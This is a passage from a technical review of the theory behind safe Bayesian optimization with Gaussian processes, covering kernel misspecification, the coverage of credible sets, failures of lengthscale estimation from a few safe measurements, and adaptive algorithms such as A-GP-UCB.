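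Fitting can also do harm when the kernel is adequate. If f belongs to the RKHS, κ̂ is at most ‖f‖/√n. With 100 measurements and β = 2, the fitted interval is then at most a fifth as wide as the interval based on ‖f‖, which is guaranteed to contain f. The fitted interval may still contain f, but the proof no longer applies. Multiplying κ̂ by √n would restore the guarantee, but Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this has any statistical justification.

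*Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026) studies how to estimate the prediction variance when the kernel's assumed smoothness is wrong. One of its theorems assumes at most three inputs and a known noise variance.

### Noise in the measurements

Real measurements contain noise, which greatly slows learning. *Convergence Guarantees for Gaussian Process Means With Misspecified Likelihoods and Smoothness* (Wynne, Briol and Girolami, 2020) proves bounds on the error of the GP mean, though not on σ(x), for both exact and noisy data. For a function of one input with Sobolev order 2, measured at evenly spread inputs, going from 10 to 100 exact measurements reduces the bound on the root-mean-square error by a factor of 100. With independent Gaussian noise of known variance and the best choice of kernel, the same increase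 in data reduces the bound by a factor of 2.5.

With noisy data, the kernel that gives the smallest error bound can violate an assumption of the safety proof. The bound is smallest when the RKHS has the same order as the function if there is no noise, but when its order is higher by d/2 if there is noise, so that the function resembles the GP's draws. In the noisy case, a function with exactly the stated order lies outside the RKHS, so the proof has no valid norm bound B.

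Wynne and colleagues also allow the noise model to be wrong. Measurement errors need not be Gaussian or independent, and they affect the bound only through the expected norm of the error vector. A fixed number of faulty readings therefore has little effect on the root-mean-square error, because their influence shrinks like 1/√n as the number of readings n grows. If a constant share of the readings is faulty, the bound does not shrink. The bound on the largest error over the domain, which matters more for safety, does not shrink even with a single faulty reading. The bounds are uninformative for noise with infinite variance.

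All the rates above are for kernels whose RKHS is a Sobolev space. Wynne and colleagues leave infinitely smooth kernels such as the SE to future work, so the most direct evidence on fitting an SE model to a rough function comes from simulations. These theorems also either describe what happens for one function as data accumulate or bound an average error, which differs from measuring how often an interval contains the truth over repeated noisy datasets.

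### The cost of a kernel that is too rough

Sobolev spaces are nested, so a function in one also belongs to every space of lower order. If a user picks too small a ν, the function is therefore still in the RKHS, and the norm-based bound still holds provided B is at least the function's norm under the new kernel.

The adjustment to B for a rougher kernel is small. The kernels' Fourier transforms show that, with one input and the same lengthscale and signal variance, replacing ν = 5/2 with ν = 3/2 raises a function's norm by at most 3%, and replacing the SE kernel with a Matérn of ν = 3/2 raises it by at most 8%. Replacing a rougher kernel with a smoother one can make the norm infinite.

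A rougher kernel gives wider intervals and needs more measurements. Halfway between two exact measurements one lengthscale apart, the standard deviation is 0.17 with the SE kernel and 0.41 with the Matérn kernel of ν = 3/2, for a signal variance of 1. The gap grows as data are added. For a function of one input, reducing the standard deviation by a factor of 1,000 takes about 16 times as many evenly spread measurements with ν = 5/2 and 100 times as many with ν = 3/2.

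The loss is smaller at the edge of the safe set, where the algorithm extrapolates. Close to a single exact measurement, the standard deviation rises √3 times as steeply with the Matérn kernel of ν = 3/2 as with the SE kernel, so for a large B each step outwards is shorter by a factor of about 1.7. A drone would need about 70 per cent more steps, which is inconvenient but can be calculated in advance.

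Karvonen and colleagues prove that if the function is roughly twice as smooth as the RKHS requires, the intervals become too wide even after fitting the scale. With ν = 3/2 and one input, their upper bound on the ratio of error to standard deviation falls like 1/n.

### Measurements that cluster in the safe set

The reassuring results about the mean depend on how evenly the inputs are spread. When the kernel is too smooth, Tuo and Wang's bound on the average error is proportional to

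h^ν₀ · ρ^(ν−ν₀)

and the mesh ratio ρ can be very large. They tested this with one input, true smoothness 1.5 and assumed smoothness 3.5, using between 20 and 150 measurements and 100 random functions for each number. On a grid, the largest error fell like n^−1.50, or about twentyfold over that range. With inputs placed at random it fell like n^−0.11, by about a fifth in total, and the fit to that trend was poor. A small overestimate did little damage: with true smoothness 1.1 and assumed smoothness 1.3, random inputs still gave a rate of 0.90.

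SafeOpt's inputs are usually less evenly spaced than random ones, because the algorithm is not allowed to measure outside the safe set. Suppose the domain is the interval from 0 to 1, only the left half is certified, and the algorithm has spread 50 measurements evenly over that half. Then h is about 0.5, q is 0.005 and ρ is about 100. More measurements in the left half reduce q but do not change h, so the bound gets worse with every round. Strictly, the bound does not apply here, because it requires h to be small. If the algorithm measures the same input twice, q is zero.

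SafeOpt's dangerous decisions concern inputs beyond the last measurement, where the GP extrapolates from a few neighbours. Even if the safe set were treated as the whole domain, within which the inputs may well be evenly spread, the theorems would describe only the error between measurements.

Wynne and colleagues give a guarantee for Bayesian optimization with exact measurements and a kernel of the wrong smoothness. To spread out the inputs, the guarantee requires the algorithm to measure only those whose standard deviation is at least a fixed fraction of the largest one in the domain. Early in a safe run, the standard deviation is usually largest far outside the safe set, and it may be too small at every certified input to meet this requirement. An algorithm following the rule would then have to stop or try an uncertified input.

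## Theorems on how often Bayesian credible sets contain the true function

For a model with a small, fixed number of parameters, the frequentist coverage of a 95% credible set is usually close to 95% when the dataset is large, but no such rule holds for unknown functions. Cox (1993) and Freedman (1999) found credible sets with coverage far below the stated level in one of the simplest models of an unknown function. Later theorems show which combinations of prior and function cause this failure and what a user must assume to rule it out.

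### A prior smoother or rougher than the function

Most of these theorems use an idealized form of GP regression called the white noise model. Write the function as a sum of waves of increasing frequency with coefficients f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. The data are one noisy reading of each coefficient,

Yᵢ = fᵢ + Zᵢ/√n

where the Zᵢ are independent standard normal variables and n plays the role of the number of measurements. The prior gives fᵢ a mean of zero and a variance of i^−(1+2ν). For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν on one input, the variances fall at the same rate. The posterior for each coefficient is Gaussian with

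mean = n Yᵢ / (i^(1+2ν) + n)

variance = 1 / (i^(1+2ν) + n)

Let N = n^(1/(1+2ν)). The posterior mean follows the data for coefficients with index well below N and is close to zero for those with index well above N, where the prior dominates.

The posterior's spread comes mainly from the first N coefficients, each with a variance of roughly 1/n, so the squared spread is about N/n, or N^(−2ν). The bias is the error that remains after averaging over the noise. It comes mainly from coefficients around N and above, which the posterior mean shrinks towards zero. If the true coefficients satisfy fᵢ² = i^−(1+2ν₀), the squared bias is about N^(−2ν₀), and therefore

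bias / spread ≈ N^(ν−ν₀) = n^((ν−ν₀)/(1+2ν))

With ν = 5/2 and ν₀ = 3/2, ten times as much data makes this ratio about 1.5 times as large. The same pair gave a tenfold increase for exact measurements in the previous section, so noise slows the failure but does not prevent it.

The credible set in these theorems is a ball around the posterior mean, with distance measured as a root mean square over the domain. The squared distance is a sum of many independent terms, so for large n it hardly varies under the posterior, and a 99% ball is barely larger than a 95% ball. If the bias is well above the radius, the ball misses the true function in nearly every dataset, and raising the credibility level does not help.

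*Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors* (Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2011) studies inverse problems, in which the data measure a transformed version of the function. It proves that coverage can fall to 0 when the prior is smoother than the true function, and that it rises to 1 when the prior is rougher. *Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations* (2018) finds the same pattern in a related setting and calls the coverage of over-smooth priors "disastrous".

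A rougher prior therefore seems cautious, like the advice to start with short lengthscales, but Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2013) describe two drawbacks in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*. It makes the estimate less accurate, and a user who doesn't know how smooth the function is can't tell whether a given prior is rougher than the function.

### Choosing the smoothness from the data

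The usual solution is to choose the value of ν that maximizes the marginal likelihood and use it in the posterior. Earlier work had shown that the resulting estimate converges almost as fast as it would if the user knew the true smoothness. Szabó and colleagues prove that for some true functions, there are nevertheless infinitely many sample sizes at which the posterior's credible sets almost always miss the function.

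The counterexample is a function with long gaps in its frequencies. With n observations, noise hides the coefficients above some cutoff frequency. If the cutoff lies at the end of a gap, the function looks smoother than it is, so the fitted ν is too large and the credible ball is too small. More data correct the error until the cutoff reaches the next gap.

One simulation used a function combining two slow waves, a fast ripple with an amplitude of 2.8, and some components at far higher frequencies. The data measured the function's integral, which weakens fast ripples. At n = 1,000, the ripple shifts its own reading by only 0.4 standard deviations of the noise, which is too little to detect. At some values of n, the credible set was very narrow although the posterior mean was far from the true function.

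To exclude such functions, they introduce the polished-tail condition. For fixed constants L₀, m₀ and ρ ≥ 2, it requires

Σ fᵢ² over all i ≥ m  ≤  L₀ · Σ fᵢ² over i from m to ρm,  for every m ≥ m₀

The left side is the total strength of all frequencies from m upwards, and the sum on the right covers only the first block of them. A function violates the condition if it has a long gap in its frequencies followed by a strong burst. If a function satisfies the condition, the ball, widened by a large enough constant factor L, provably contains it with probability tending to 1. The ball still shrinks at a nearly optimal rate.

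They argue that the condition excludes few functions. Almost every draw from any of their priors satisfies it for some m₀, and removing the excluded functions does not make the estimation problem much easier. Neither argument is very reassuring for safety. The first applies only to someone who already believes the prior. They also point out that changing only the high frequencies of any function can turn it into one that the credible sets miss. The change can be too small to show up in the data, so no dataset can confirm the condition. L also depends on L₀, which the user doesn't know.

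*Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016) uses a more general polished-tail condition to handle a wider class of priors. *Frequentist Coverage of Bayes Posteriors in Nonlinear Inverse Problems with Gaussian Priors* (2024) develops a framework for proving coverage when a partial differential equation links the function to the data.

Sniekers and van der Vaart (2015), in *Adaptive Bayesian credible sets in regression with a Gaussian process prior*, study a setting closer to ordinary GP regression. They take n noisy measurements at fixed inputs, keep the shape of the kernel fixed and estimate only the signal variance c. Their good-bias condition requires that multiplying c by any K > 1 reduces a bias term by at least a factor of K^a, for some fixed a > 0. In one of their methods, this term is the squared bias of the posterior mean.

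The condition works because the fit balances bias against variance. Raising c loosens the prior, which lowers the bias and raises the variance. If the bias falls steadily as c rises, the two terms end up at a similar size, and a widened credible set covers the function. If the bias stays level over a long range of c, the fitted value can fall at the low end of that range, where the variance is smaller but the bias may be much larger than the posterior spread. The credible set is then too narrow, even though the estimate is about as accurate as any choice of c would make it.

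Their main theorem covers the function's values at all the measured inputs jointly. A corollary covers separate intervals at those inputs, again widened by an unspecified constant. For any share below 100%, such as 95%, the probability that at least that share of the intervals contain the true value tends to 1, provided the prior also leaves similar uncertainty at nearly all of the inputs. In a safe run, the remaining 5% of intervals could be exactly those at the edge of the safe set, and the corollary does not cover unmeasured inputs.

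### Why no method can be both honest and fully adaptive

Conditions like these are unavoidable. A confidence set is honest over a class of functions if it reaches its stated coverage even for the worst function in the class. It is adaptive if it becomes narrower at the best possible rate whenever the true function is smoother than the class requires. Szabó and colleagues cite Low (1997) for the result that, in general, no method, Bayesian or not, achieves both over a range of smoothness classes.

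An example with 10,000 evenly spaced measurements between 0 and 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1 shows why. One candidate function is zero everywhere, and the other is zero except for a triangular dip around some input x, with sides of slope 1 and a depth of 0.01. The dip affects about 200 measurements, each by at most a tenth of the noise standard deviation. The two functions therefore produce such similar data that the probability of any event differs by at most 0.32 between them.

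Suppose a method's intervals have 95% coverage at x for every function with slopes up to 1. If the function has the dip, the interval must contain −0.01 in 95% of datasets. Because the dip is hard to detect, the interval must also contain −0.01 in at least 63% of datasets when the function is flat. It must contain 0 in 95% of those datasets, so it contains both values, and is at least 0.01 wide, in at least 58% of them. Someone who knew that the function was constant could use an interval only 0.004 wide. The ratio between these widths grows with more data, because the depth of an undetectable dip shrinks like n^(−1/3) and the width of the narrow interval shrinks like n^(−1/2).

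Balls in root-mean-square distance are an exception. Robins and van der Vaart (2006), among others, showed that such a ball can be honest over functions of some minimum smoothness and still adapt to functions up to twice as smooth. The user has to know both the minimum smoothness and a bound on the size of the function, which Szabó and colleagues consider "somewhat theoretical".

SafeOpt's guarantee is honest but not adaptive, because its bounds do not narrow if the function is smoother than assumed. Fitting the hyperparameters gives adaptive bounds instead, but even a better fitting method would still need an assumption about what the data do not show.

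### The SE kernel with a fitted lengthscale

With a fitted Matérn-type prior, the functions that credible sets miss are unusual ones with gaps in their frequencies. With an SE kernel, credible sets miss a much wider range of functions. Hadji and Szabó (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, studied a prior that approximates the SE kernel. Coefficient *i* has variance e^(−*i*/*a*)/*a*, and increasing *a* corresponds to shortening the lengthscale. They estimated *a* by maximizing the marginal likelihood.

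Their negative theorem covers what they call self-similar functions, whose coefficients stay within fixed factors of a power law:

m ≤ i^(1+2ν₀) fᵢ² ≤ M for every i, with m > 0

For every such function, the coverage of the fitted credible ball tends to 0, even if the ball is widened by a factor that grows more slowly than √(log n). These functions satisfy the polished-tail condition, so the credible ball from the fitted Matérn-type prior of Szabó and colleagues does cover them once it is widened by a constant factor.

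A rough calculation explains the factor √(log n). The data determine roughly N = a log(n/a) coefficients, and the squared radius of the posterior is about N/n. The log marginal likelihood contains a misfit term, n times the squared bias, and a penalty for flexibility. Because the prior variances fall exponentially, this penalty is of order a(log n)², or N log n, for only N coefficients. Maximizing the marginal likelihood makes the two terms similar in size, so the squared bias is about log n times the squared radius. With the Matérn-type prior, the penalty is of order N and the extra logarithm does not arise.

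The failure develops slowly, since √(log n) is 2.1 at n = 100 and 3.0 at n = 10,000. But for analytic functions whose coefficients fall fast enough, roughly the kind the SE kernel describes, the fitted ball's coverage tends to 1 after the ball is widened by a constant.

Hadji and Szabó prove that two repairs restore coverage. The first is to widen the ball by a constant times log n, which works for all polished-tail functions. The second is to multiply the fitted a by log n, which shortens the lengthscale, and then widen the ball only by a constant. They prove that the second repair works for the self-similar functions.

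They tested both repairs in ordinary regression with the actual SE kernel. The inputs were random, and the noise had a variance of 1/2, which the procedure had to estimate. They repeated the experiment 100 times and counted how often the 95% interval at each of three inputs contained the true value. In these tests they applied no further constant factor.

| Method | n | Coverage at x = 0.25 | At x = 0.3188 | At x = 0.75 | Average width |
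|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual fit | 100 | 84% | 1% | 98% | 0.40 |
| Usual fit | 1,000 | 57% | 0% | 97% | 0.18 |
| Interval widened by log n | 100 | 100% | 96% | 100% | 1.82 |
| Interval widened by log n | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Fitted a multiplied by log n | 100 | 98% | 35% | 99% | 0.75 |
| Fitted a multiplied by log n | 1,000 | 97% | 50% | 98% | 0.43 |

The function reaches its maximum in a sharp peak at the input 0.3188. Oversmoothing flattens the peak, so the interval ends up too low, which would be harmless in a safe run. But flipping the function upside down simply flips the model's fit, so if the peak were an equally sharp dip, the usual fit would put the interval above the true value in 99 or 100 of the 100 datasets.

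Hadji and Szabó prefer the second repair, multiplying a by log n, because its intervals are less than half as wide as those of the first. For safety, the first is better according to the table, because the second has only 35% to 55% coverage at the sharpest point across the three sample sizes they tried.

The result was similar when the data recorded only success or failure, as they might when a machine attempts a task. With 500 observations, the credible sets from the usual fit covered the peak in 12% of datasets. Adjusting the lengthscale raised this to 45%, and widening the sets by log n raised it to 100%. In their plots for ordinary regression, a fitted Matérn kernel also follows the function better than the usual SE fit, but they left the Matérn kernel out of the coverage counts because it took too long to compute.

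### Intervals at one input and bands over all inputs

Yang, Bhattacharya and Pati (2017), in *Frequentist coverage and sup-norm convergence rate in Gaussian process regression*, analyse the usual intervals μ(x) ± βσ(x) and constant-width bands that must contain the function at every input at once. They assume random inputs and a known noise variance, and they set the signal variance by a formula that depends on n instead of fitting it to the data.

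If the function is smoother than the kernel requires, the coverage settles slightly above the stated level. For a Matérn kernel on one input, a 95% interval ends up with 97.6% coverage when ν = 3/2 and 96.9% when ν = 5/2. The coverage is too high because the posterior variance allows for some bias as well as noise, but the bias becomes negligible for such a smooth function. For ν = 3/2, the interval is about 15% wider than necessary.

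If the kernel is too smooth, the coverage tends to 0 for some functions, both at a single input and for the whole band. If the smoothness matches exactly, the coverage depends on the function, and Yang and colleagues show that it can approach any value between 0 and 1 for a suitable sequence of functions in the matching class. A user who guesses the smoothness correctly therefore has no coverage guarantee unless they choose a kernel somewhat rougher than that guess.

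The simulations used 1,000 datasets at each sample size, and the bands were checked at 200 inputs. With ν = 0.15, which is slightly rougher than the function requires, the 90% band contained the function in 94% of datasets at n = 200 and in 99% at n = 2,000. With ν = 1.2, the band contained the function in none of the datasets, at any sample size.

The function in this test also shows that a root-mean-square criterion can miss a local failure. Its coefficients shrink, on the whole, at the same rate as those of a typical draw from a Matérn GP with ν = 1.2, so the kernel that failed every time is a good match by that criterion. The failure occurs near x = 0.318, where the waves line up and produce a sharp corner. Even with a signal variance that does not change with n, the bias there shrinks like N^(−0.7) and the standard deviation like N^(−1.2). The interval at the corner therefore fails for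 large n, although the average error and the average width shrink at the same rate.

### What a safe run would need in addition

A safe optimization algorithm makes decisions about individual inputs, but a ball in root-mean-square distance barely constrains the function at any one input. On a domain of length 1, a ball of radius 0.1 contains functions that lie 1 unit below the posterior mean over 1% of the domain. If the safety threshold is 0 and the mean is 0.5, the true function can lie in the ball and still fall below the threshold at some inputs.

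The bands of Yang and colleagues hold at every input, but only for one dataset whose size the user fixed in advance, whereas SafeOpt's proof requires the bounds to hold after every measurement. If the bands after 30 successive flights each had 95% coverage and failed independently, all 30 would hold in about 21% of runs. Real failures are not independent, because successive bands share most of their data, but these theorems don't give the probability that all the bands in a run hold.

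These theorems also assume that the noise does not influence the inputs, which are fixed beforehand, random, or replaced by the white noise model. They therefore do not cover SafeOpt's inputs, which depend on earlier noisy scores, although the norm-based theorem does.

The positive results describe what happens as the number of measurements n grows, and most of them widen the credible set by a constant that nobody has calculated for a real problem. Hadji and Szabó's regression simulations began at 100 measurements and Yang and colleagues' at 200, while the drone made 30 flights in total.

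## Estimating the lengthscale from a few safe observations

A safe run has to certify its first new input after only a few measurements, all close together. At that stage, the usual method of estimating the lengthscale can return a value that is several times too long, or even infinite.

### What the marginal likelihood rewards

The usual method chooses the hyperparameters that maximize the marginal likelihood. For n measurements y, its logarithm is

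log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + λI) − (n/2) log 2π

Rasmussen (2016), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, interprets the log marginal likelihood as a data fit term combined with a complexity penalty. The fit term becomes strongly negative when the data vary in a way the kernel makes unlikely, for example when two neighbouring inputs have very different values and the lengthscale is long. The determinant in the penalty measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible datasets. With a short lengthscale, almost any set of values is plausible, so each one gets little density, whereas a long lengthscale concentrates the density on nearly constant datasets.

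The log marginal likelihood is also the sum of the log densities that the model assigns to each measurement given the earlier ones. A model therefore scores well if its predictions are narrow and accurate at the inputs already tried. Its predictions at untried inputs, which are the ones that matter for safety, do not affect the score.

### Two measurements

With two exact measurements y₁ and y₂, a prior mean of zero, a signal variance of 1 and an assumed correlation r between the two values, the formula becomes

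−2 log p = (y₁ + y₂)² / (2(1 + r)) + (y₁ − y₂)² / (2(1 − r)) + log(1 − r²) + constant

If the two values are equal, the second fraction is zero and the first stays finite, while log(1 − r²) falls without limit as r approaches 1. The likelihood is therefore highest at r = 1, where the lengthscale is infinite.

Now let the values differ by a small amount Δy at inputs a distance Δx apart. The best correlation satisfies 1 − r ≈ (Δy)²/2. For the SE kernel, 1 − r is about (Δx)²/(2ℓ²), so the estimate is

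ℓ ≈ Δx / Δy

The estimated lengthscale is the inverse of the observed slope. For f(x) = cos x, measured at 0 and 0.3, the values are 1 and 0.955, and the estimate is 6.7. The cosine rises through zero once every 2π units, which is the average rate for a draw from a squared exponential (SE) model with a lengthscale of 1, so the estimate is almost seven times too long. Fitting the signal variance as well only changes the estimate to 6.6. A Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 gives an estimate of 11.5, but a lengthscale of 1.7 would match the cosine's rate.

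With a safety threshold of 0 and β = 2, the fitted SE model certifies every input from 0.3 up to about 3.8, but the cosine is negative from 1.57 onwards. At x = 3.14, where the cosine reaches its minimum of −1, the model's lower bound is 0.22. With a lengthscale of 1, the same two measurements certify inputs only up to 0.91, all of which are safe.

A third exact measurement, at 0.15, would reveal the curvature and lower the estimate to about 1.5. But the value there is only 0.011 above the straight line between the other two, so even moderate noise would hide the curvature.

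Noise also makes infinite estimates common. With a known noise variance λ, the best correlation satisfies 1 − r ≈ (Δy)²/2 − λ. The estimated lengthscale is infinite if the right-hand side is negative, which happens whenever the two measurements differ by less than about 1.4 noise standard deviations. For the cosine measured at 0 and 0.3 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate is infinite in about two-thirds of repeated datasets.

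### A flat likelihood and several peaks

The fitted model uses the lengthscale with the highest likelihood as though it were known, and ignoring the uncertainty makes errors in that estimate more harmful. Suppose the two noisy measurements happen to equal the true values, 1 and 0.955. The table gives the likelihood of several lengthscales, relative to the highest, and the range of inputs that the model would certify as safe with each one.

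| Lengthscale | Relative likelihood | Certified up to x = |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 4.67 |
| Infinite | 1.00 | no limit |

The data favour an infinite lengthscale over a lengthscale of 1 by a factor of only 2.2, which is very weak evidence. Yet the choice between them determines whether the algorithm stops at 0.83 or certifies the whole domain. With an infinite lengthscale, the model treats the function as an unknown constant, so its standard deviation is 0.07 everywhere, even far from the data.

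Capone and colleagues describe the same problem for small datasets in general. Short and long lengthscales both explain the data, and the likelihood may fall only slowly on either side of its maximum, so the true lengthscale can be much shorter than the fitted one.

The likelihood can also have several peaks, as Williams shows in the lecture slides *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*. This often happens when the user fits the noise variance too, because scattered values can come from a slowly varying function with a lot of noise or a rapidly varying function with little noise. A scikit-learn example, reproduced in W3Cschool's *Gaussian process regression with noise-level estimation*, has one peak for each explanation. The peak with the shorter lengthscale is higher, but a gradient-based optimizer can end up at either, depending on its starting value. In a safe run, the long-lengthscale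 peak gives wider intervals near the observations because of the extra noise, but may give much narrower ones far from them.

### Why a safe run collects misleading data

Ordinary Bayesian optimization can place its first measurements all over the domain, but a safe run starts from known safe inputs, which often lie in a region where the machine works well and small changes make little difference. Near a peak with curvature c, a step of length Δx lowers the value by about c(Δx)²/2, and the two-point estimate becomes

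ℓ ≈ 2 / (c Δx)

Smaller steps produce longer estimated lengthscales. For exact measurements of the cosine, starting at its peak, a step of 0.3 gives an estimate of 6.7 and a step of 0.1 gives 20. A user who takes small steps out of caution therefore gets a more overconfident model, which can expand the safe set far too early.

The estimate depends heavily on the starting point. If the same run begins at x = 0.785, half the distance to the threshold, a step of 0.3 to the right gives an estimate of 1.2, which is nearly correct. The danger is greatest when a run starts on a plateau with a cliff beyond it, and there may be no problem when it starts on a slope.

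The restriction also affects later data. As long as the run stays safe, every measured input has a true value above the threshold, so the data never include the large drops below it that would point to a short lengthscale.

These calculations show only the direction of the error in simple cases. Measuring its typical size in real runs would take an experiment that fits the same model twice, once to the data from a safe run and once to the same number of measurements spread over the whole domain.

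### Theorems on fitted hyperparameters

The estimated lengthscale can also be infinite with more than two measurements. Karvonen and Oates (2022) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* that, with two or more exact measurements, the estimate is infinite exactly when all the values differ from the prior mean by the same constant. The standard deviation is then zero at every input. The theorem assumes a fixed prior mean and a stationary kernel of the Matérn type. For the SE kernel with one input variable, they prove that constant data give an infinite estimate.

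They call the problem ill-posed because arbitrarily small changes to nearly constant data can lead to predictive distributions that hardly overlap. Their realistic examples include Bayesian optimization in a region where the function is constant.

If the data are not exactly constant, the estimated lengthscale is finite, but Karvonen and Oates could not prove how large it is when the data are nearly constant. The formula Δx/Δy gives its size only for two measurements. Also fitting the signal variance or the prior mean does not remove the problem, nor does choosing the lengthscale by leave-one-out cross-validation.

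Another of their theorems covers kernels with a separate lengthscale for each input. If the measurements form a grid and the values do not change along one input, the estimated lengthscale for that input is infinite. This is useful when the input is irrelevant everywhere. But if a controller gain has no effect only near the starting point, the fitted model's predictions do not depend on that gain at all, and the model may classify settings as safe that would crash the machine.

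Modelling noise makes the predictions well-posed if the lengthscale estimate changes continuously with the data, but it does not make them safe. In a numerical test with three measurements and a Matérn kernel, Karvonen and Oates found that the estimate became infinite when the assumed noise was large enough, and that it took less noise when the data were closer to constant. The two-point formula has the same threshold effect. Software usually caps the lengthscale, but for constant data the estimate is then likely to equal the cap, so an arbitrary software setting determines the safe set.

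Bull proves that expected improvement, an algorithm that tries the input with the greatest expected gain over the best value found so far, can fail because of the signal variance instead. The proof assumes exact measurements, a kernel of finite smoothness, and lengthscales that stay between fixed limits. If the user fits the signal variance by maximum likelihood, then for some functions in the RKHS the algorithm will, with probability as close to 1 as desired, never get close to the optimum. These functions are constant over some intervals but otherwise unremarkable.

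This happens because the fitted signal variance is at most ‖f‖²/n, which shrinks towards zero as the run continues. The model's intervals become too narrow, and expected improvement stops exploring. Bull fixes this by leaving out the division by n, and the algorithm then converges about as fast as it does with fixed hyperparameters. This does not make the bounds safe, however, because the quantity that replaces the fitted variance is only a lower limit on ‖f‖². The intervals can still be too narrow, which would make SafeOpt expand into regions it should avoid.

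More data don't necessarily settle the lengthscale either. Zhang (2004), in *Inconsistent Estimation and Asymptotically Equal Interpolations in Model-Based Geostatistics*, assumes that the function is a draw from a Matérn GP with known ν and at most three inputs, and that the measurements become ever denser within a bounded region. Under these assumptions, no method can estimate the signal variance κ² and the lengthscale ℓ separately, however many measurements there are. Maximum likelihood can recover only the ratio

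κ² / ℓ^(2ν)

With ν = 3/2, for example, no amount of data can reliably distinguish a model from one with twice the lengthscale and eight times the signal variance.

For interpolation this hardly matters, because two models with the same ratio eventually make the same predictions. Outside the measured region they can still disagree. For example, with ν = 1/2, one model might have a signal variance and lengthscale of 1, and another might have 4 for both. At a distance of 0.1 beyond the last exact measurement, their standard deviations are 0.43 and 0.44. At a distance of 1 they are 0.93 and 1.25. The ambiguity therefore matters much more for large steps outwards than for small ones. A user who combines a fitted lengthscale from one model with a different signal variance loses even the ratio that the data did determine.

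### Choosing the lengthscale before the run

Fixing the hyperparameters by hand, as the drone team did, avoids all these estimation failures and provides the fixed kernel that the safety proof requires. But Bull notes that the user then has to specify the characteristic scales of an unknown function. If the choice is too optimistic, a short run will not reliably show it.

As a compromise, the user can put a prior on the lengthscale and maximize the product of the likelihood and the prior density instead of the likelihood alone. Karvonen and Oates prove that, for Matérn-type kernels with smoothness ν and n exact measurements, the estimate is always finite if the prior density falls faster than ℓ^(−νn) at long lengthscales. A log-normal prior meets this condition for every n. An inverse-gamma prior falls only as a fixed power of ℓ, so it fails the condition once n is large enough.

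A finite estimate can still be far too long. In the example with two noisy measurements, a normal prior with standard deviation 0.5 on the logarithm of the lengthscale gives an estimate of 1.2 if the lengthscale's prior median is 1, and 5.2 if it is 5. The data barely change the estimate, so this method is close to fixing the lengthscale by hand. Karvonen and Oates call it "rather arbitrary" for the same reason. Averaging over the lengthscale's posterior instead of taking its maximum uses the same prior but keeps some of the uncertainty.

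Data from an earlier machine or a simulator can give a better estimate of the lengthscale than a few safe observations, because they may include unsafe inputs and cover the whole domain. They are also independent of the noise in the new run, so the kernel is fixed in the sense the proof requires. The user has to assume that the new function varies no faster than the old one. A simulator that leaves out friction, backlash or a motor's limits may produce a smooth score where the real machine's score drops sharply, and the lengthscale fitted to it will be too long near the drop.

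Without such data, the user can fit the hyperparameters to the first few measurements and then freeze them. *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* (2007) notes that its convergence results, which assume a known kernel, still hold in this case. The norm-based safety bound can also hold if the GP predicts only from later measurements and B is valid for the fitted kernel. But a bad estimate then stays uncorrected, and the first measurements in a safe run are the least informative.

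### Re-fitting during the run

Re-fitting the lengthscale after every measurement can correct a bad early estimate, but it breaks the proof of the safety bound. The proof uses a positive random quantity that each new measurement multiplies by a factor. The expected value of this factor, given the past, is at most 1 because the kernel determines the factor's form before the noise arrives. Re-fitting changes all the earlier factors and makes them depend on a lengthscale chosen using those same noisy measurements. Their expected value can then exceed 1, so the stated probability of failure no longer holds.

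The norm bound B may also fail, because ‖f‖ changes with the lengthscale and can become infinite under an SE kernel. Fiedler and colleagues keep their hyperparameters fixed and note that theoretical guarantees for adapting them during a run are only slowly emerging.

Re-fitting can also withdraw certificates that the algorithm has already used. In the exact cosine example, the first fit certifies inputs up to 3.8. If the next trial happens to be at 1.5, where the value is 0.07, the fitted lengthscale drops from 6.7 to about 1.5, and the new model certifies inputs only slightly beyond 1.5. It would be luck to get this correction in time, because SafeOpt prefers inputs with wide intervals, which here lie near the edge of the safe set. At 3.8 the cosine is −0.79, so the trial that corrects the lengthscale would itself be unsafe.

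The original SafeOpt cannot correct its intervals after a re-fit, because it intersects each new interval with all the earlier ones. The new interval may not overlap the old one, which leaves the intersection empty. A user who re-fits therefore has to discard the old intervals and let the safe set shrink. This keeps the algorithm from repeating a mistake, but inputs it has already tried under the old model may have been unsafe.

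## Proved guarantees when the kernel, lengthscale or norm is unknown

Re-fitting makes the kernel depend on the noise, which the safety proof does not allow. Some algorithms instead change the lengthscale or the norm bound by a rule that the proof takes into account, and others widen the bounds on the function to cover a limited error in the model. Most theorems about these algorithms limit regret rather than unsafe trials. The regret of a trial is the gap between the function's best value and its value at the input tried, and an algorithm has "no regret" if its average regret tends to zero as the number of trials grows. A crash counts only as a trial with a poor score and adds at most 2B to the total regret, so a no-regret algorithm may crash the drone many times as long as crashes become rare.

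### Shortening the lengthscale on a schedule

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019) introduced A-GP-UCB in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*. It builds on GP-UCB, the algorithm of Srinivas and colleagues, which always tries the input with the highest upper confidence bound. A-GP-UCB starts with a guessed lengthscale θ₀ and norm bound B₀ and changes both as the run continues:

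θₜ = θ₀ / g(t)

Bₜ = b(t) g(t)ᵈ B₀

The functions g and b start at 1 and never decrease. By Bull's lemma, shortening the lengthscale keeps every function in the RKHS and multiplies its norm by at most g^(d/2), so the factor gᵈ in Bₜ is large enough to cover the increase. Once θₜ is short enough and Bₜ large enough for the true function, they remain so for the rest of the run.

The theorem limits the cumulative regret after t trials, with probability at least 1 − δ, to

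2B t₀ + βₜ √(C t Γₜ)

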